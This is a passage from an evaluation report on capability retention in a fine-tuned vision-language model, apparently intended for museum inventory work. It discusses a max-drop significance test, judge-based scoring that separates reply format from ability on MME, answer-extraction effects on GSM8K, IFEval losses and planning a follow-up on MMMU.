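| Perception (MME, 1,057 pictures) | 50 | – | −524 | −568 to −480 | Format changed |

Kübler and colleagues' "max drop" test checks whether chance could explain the largest drop in a battery of benchmarks. It simulates the whole battery many times, assuming that each changed answer was as likely to be a gain as a loss, and records the largest standardised drop each time. If the observed drop is larger than nearly all of these, chance is an unlikely explanation. Both losses in the table meet that standard.

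On MME, 23% of the fine-tuned model's replies are short catalogue entries, like its training examples, with no clear "yes" or "no". To separate format from ability, the evaluator has a judge decide what each reply from both models means, and reviews a sample of the judge's decisions. With this scoring, the base model gets 1,642 and the fine-tuned model 1,618. The change of −24 points has an interval from −47 to −1, which just passes the margin. The fine-tuned model can still recognize what is in the pictures, but software that expects a plain "yes" or "no" will have trouble with its replies.

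Testers should score both models by the same rule. Singh found that a different rule for extracting answers raised one unmodified model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same replies.

With reasoning off, the fine-tuned model's replies to GSM8K problems end in a readable number, but the number is often wrong, so the drop in score isn't a format failure. The museum can leave reasoning on for inventories or add mathematics problems to the training data. The IFEval loss is also real, since the loose score falls by nearly as much as the strict one. Most of the newly failed prompts set a word limit.

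For MMMU, the evaluator can report only that the loss is unlikely to be more than 3.8 points. Asking each question several times would narrow the interval, perhaps enough to reach a verdict. The evaluator should plan that follow-up before the main run, because collecting more answers until the model passes the test makes it more likely that the report will falsely claim the ability was retained.
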